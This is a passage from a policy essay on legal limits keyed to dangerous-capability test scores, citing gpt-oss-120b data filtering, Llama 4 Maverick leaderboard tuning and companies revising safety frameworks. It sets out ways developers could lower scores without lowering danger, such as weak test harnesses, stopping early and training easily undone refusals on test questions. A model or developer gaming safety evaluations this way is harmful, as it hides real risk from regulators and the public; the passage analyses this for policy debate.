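One of the less bad ways for a developer to get a low test score is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model knows less about pathogens. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, then fine-tuned a version to be as harmful as possible and concluded that even that version stayed below the "High" threshold. If the conclusion is right, the limit worked as intended, because OpenAI stayed under it by releasing a less dangerous model. Using better algorithms to shrink a training run has no such benefit, since the smaller run can produce a model that is just as dangerous.

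The other ways lower the score without reducing the danger. A developer can test with a poor harness, stop looking once the result is acceptable, or train the model to refuse the test questions in a way that users can easily undo. Companies have tuned models for tests before. In 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public chatbot ranking differed from the version it released. Meta wanted a high score, but a legal limit would reward developers for tuning models to score low.

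The easiest way for a company to adapt is to change the limit. Under the American state laws, a company whose new model is about to cross a threshold in its own framework can rewrite the framework, publish the new version and comply with that. Companies do revise such commitments, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Developers can't change a compute threshold written into law, although it is a crude measure.
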